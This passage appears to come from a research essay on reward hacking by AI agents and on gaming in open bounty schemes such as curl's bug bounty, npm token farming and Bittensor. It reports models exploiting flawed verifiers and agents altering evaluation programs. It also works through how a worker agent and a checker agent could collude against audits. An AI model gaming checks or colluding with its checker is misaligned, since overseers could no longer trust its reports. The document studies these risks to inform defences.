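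Other results are less consistent. Jose and Stastny mention a replication with different models in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Further training runs with GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 produced models that hacked frequently but showed almost no misbehaviour in unrelated tests. The difference could be due to the models, the variety of loopholes or whether the models had been exposed to text about hacking beforehand. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

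There is also evidence of a narrower kind of spread, from one exploit to others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed verifier. Training GPT-OSS models on some of the exploits made them more likely to use the others, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Qwen models improved at the others only when asked to hack.

All these findings concern training rewards. A flawed bounty in a prompt could have the same lasting effect only if someone later trained the model on the transcripts.

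### Open schemes that pay per contribution

Anyone can submit work to an open scheme, so its designers don't choose the operators and may never identify them. In the following cases, people decided what to submit and received the payments. AI or simple automation made it easier to produce many submissions, but there is no sign that the agents themselves were pursuing the rewards.

In 2019, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, started paying for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 because false reports, many written with AI, were taking up too much of the reviewers' time. By Stenberg's count, the share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025.

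When reports cost little to produce, sending many careless ones can be profitable. Suppose a bounty pays 500 dollars and a careless report has one chance in a thousand of being right, so it is worth 50 cents on average. Someone who needed an hour to write it wouldn't bother, but someone who could generate it for 5 cents would gain by sending thousands. A deposit of 1 dollar, refunded only if the report is correct, would turn the average gain into a loss. It would also deter some honest participants, especially if they doubted the reviewers' judgement.

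The tea protocol shows how an automatic measure can fail without a human reviewer. It promised cryptocurrency tokens to open-source developers, based partly on how much other software depended on theirs. In November 2025, Amazon security researchers reported more than 150,000 packages in the npm software registry linked to attempts to collect these tokens. Many contained no useful code, and some listed one another as dependencies to appear more important. This is an example of splitting work, since the operators could create as many packages and links as they liked. The researchers found the packages through automated scanning and worked with the Open Source Security Foundation to have them listed as malicious.

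Bittensor is a network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency. Participants called validators score the work of others, and a validator's scores count for more if it has a larger stake, which is the amount of the currency assigned to it. Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun analysed the network's records in 2025 and found that rewards depended mainly on stake and much less on performance. A participant can therefore often earn more by acquiring stake than by doing better work. This alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because the rules deliberately give stake a large role.

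Some Bittensor validators also copied other validators' published scores instead of evaluating the work. Copying was profitable because the network rewards validators whose scores agree with the majority. The developers responded by letting validators keep new scores secret for a while, so that copiers would have only outdated ones. This makes copying less accurate, but the old scores may still be good enough if the quality of the work changes slowly.

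### What a group adds

Most of the cases so far involve a single agent and a fixed verifier. If the verifier is another agent, the two could benefit from working together against the designer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other during training. The concern is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured whether a worker and its checker agreed to accept bad work.

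The closest evidence so far comes from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which the auditor almost stopped checking and let wrong programs through, but nothing suggests that it had an agreement with the solver.

In another experiment, a model judged its own work fairly strictly. Li and colleagues asked Muse Spark 1.1 to create difficult tests for research agents and kept the version on which other agents, including copies of the same model, scored lowest. The easiest way to game this goal would have been to write impossible tests, so further copies of Muse Spark 1.1 judged whether each version was correct and feasible. In one run, they rejected what was then the hardest version as infeasible, and the process returned to an earlier one.

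The judges in that experiment gained nothing by approving bad tests, so it doesn't show what would happen if they had something to gain. Li and colleagues also tried the tests on a model from another company, to check that they weren't hard only for the models that helped create them. The selected tests were hard for that model too.

A small calculation shows why collusion would make checking more expensive. Suppose a worker earns 10 for each accepted lemma, and a checker earns 1 for each acceptance but has a net loss of 4 if an audit exposes a false one. If the designer audits a share $q$ of accepted lemmas, the checker gains on average from accepting a false lemma when

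$$1-5q>0,$$

so auditing more than 20% of them is enough to deter it. Now suppose the worker and checker share their earnings, and the worker must repay the 10 if an audit exposes the lemma. Together they gain when

$$10(1-q)+1-5q>0,$$

which is true until the designer audits more than 73%. The designer could reduce this figure by raising the penalties, or by paying the checker the same amount whether it accepts or rejects. The second change removes the checker's own reason to approve bad work, but not the worker's reason to share its 10.

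Copies of one model may overlook the same mistakes even without colluding. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of hacks and the majority decides. If they err independently, the majority misses about 10%. If all three are copies that fail on exactly the same cases, the majority still misses 20%, so the two extra checkers don't help. Lange and colleagues recommend reviewers from several model families because their system uses the same models to do research and to check it.

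A larger group also has more chances to discover a loophole. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten agents and 92% with fifty. Copies are not fully independent, so the real increase would be smaller. But once one agent has found a loophole, the others can learn it through a shared memory, just as they would learn a useful lemma.

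In Sakana AI's project, programs that changed the evaluation appeared even in some runs where parallel agents couldn't read one another's notes. Lange and colleagues don't report whether the change spread faster when agents shared their notes. In the proof market, where everyone worked in the same file, Brown and colleagues reported the wrong checker only in Charlie's case. Neither example shows how the rate of hacking changes with group size. Measuring this would require giving groups of different sizes the same flawed verifier, with and without shared notes, and recording how many agents used the loophole and how soon.
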